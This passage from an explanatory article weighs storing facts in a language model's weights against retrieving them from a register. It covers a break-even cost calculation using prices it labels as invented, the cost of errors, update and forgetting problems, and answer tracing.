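$$n = \frac{C}{s}$$

questions. All the prices in this example are invented.

| Item | Invented cost |
|---|---|
| 3,000 retrieved tokens, at $0.20 per million | $0.0006 per question |
| Search fee | $0.0004 per question |
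| Total saving | $0.001 per question |
| Computation for training | $300 |
| Preparing the data and testing the model | $700 |
| Total cost of training | $1,000 |

Storage then breaks even after 1,000 ÷ 0.001 = 1 million questions. If changing facts force the developer to retrain every three months, breaking even takes 1 million questions in each three-month period, or about 11,000 a day. Only questions that the model answers without a search count.

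The computation cost is loosely based on an estimate by Han and colleagues. They calculated that their largest run, which generated 700 million tokens and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them, would take 18.5 hours on one H100 graphics processor running constantly at its maximum rate. At a fifth of that rate, the run would take about 92 hours and cost roughly $280 at an invented price of $3 an hour. Preparing the data and testing the model could easily cost more than the computation.

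Mistakes matter too. If answering from memory raises the error rate by $e$, and each extra error costs $L$, the break-even point becomes

$$n = \frac{C}{s - eL}.$$

If storage adds one error per hundred questions and each error costs $0.05, half the saving disappears and the break-even point doubles to 2 million questions. At $0.10 per error, the whole saving disappears and storage never pays for itself. In most business uses, naming the wrong chief executive probably costs more than $0.10.

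The saving also depends on how much text the model would otherwise read. A patient record in LongHealth averages 11,700 tokens, while the register's entry for Tarnholt Ferries is one line long. Providers can also process a document once and reuse the result when it appears in many prompts, which reduces the computation retrieval needs.

This calculation leaves out speed, which may be the better reason to store facts. When Back and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B 30 questions about one long document, using adapters took less total time than putting the whole document in the prompt each time. A mixed design that retrieves text for every question loses most of this advantage.

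### Updating and tracing an answer

When Oskar Lind replaces Quill, the developer can correct the register without changing the model, but correcting the weights produces a different model from the one the developer tested. Liu and colleagues argue that for a released model, losing the link to earlier tests and approvals can be a bigger drawback than the computation required. Many released models store each weight as a rounded 4-bit code. Their method makes changes too small to alter any of these codes and stores the changes in a separate file. Removing that file restores the released model exactly, but the updated model still behaves differently, so the developer has to test it again. The file also covers a whole batch of facts, so removing it to delete one wrong name would delete the others too.

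Repeated updates caused forgetting here as well. After five later updates, one model retained only 19.3% of what it had learned in the first. Mixing some earlier training data into each update raised this to 84.8%. But in one run, an 8-billion-parameter model kept old facts and became worse at learning new ones. Its score on newly added material fell from 0.761 for the first batch to 0.376 for the last.

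Retrieval also makes it easier to check where an answer came from. The log shows which entry the model received and when, so a user can open it and see its date. If the entry is wrong, the developer can find every answer that used it. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes facts in the weights as expensive to update and difficult to trace. Good training records can show which traces named Edwin Marsh, but not whether a particular answer came from one of them, from pretraining or from a guess.

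A log doesn't prove that the model used what it retrieved. A model can receive an entry naming Lind and still name Quill from memory. But software can easily find this mistake by comparing the name in the answer with the name in the logged entry.

### Which facts to store

| Kind of fact | Where to keep it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, prices and stock levels | Register | They change, and a query finds them easily |
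| Founding years and birthplaces that users often ask about | Weights, with the register as a check | They are stable, and answering from memory is faster |
| Details of millions of rarely mentioned companies | Register | Each fact needs training but saves few look-ups |
| Terms and relationships used throughout a large set of documents | Weights and retrieval | Questions often need several documents at once |
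| Anything a user must be able to verify | Register | The answer can link to a dated entry |
| Stable facts for a device that is often offline | Weights | The model may have no connection to the register |

A developer could store Tarnholt Ferries' founding year and the routes the company has run for decades in the model's weights, and train the model to query the register for the chief executive's name. With a method such as AdaSearch, the developer would need to add a rule based on the kind of fact, so that the model queries the register for a chief executive even when it has a name stored in its weights.
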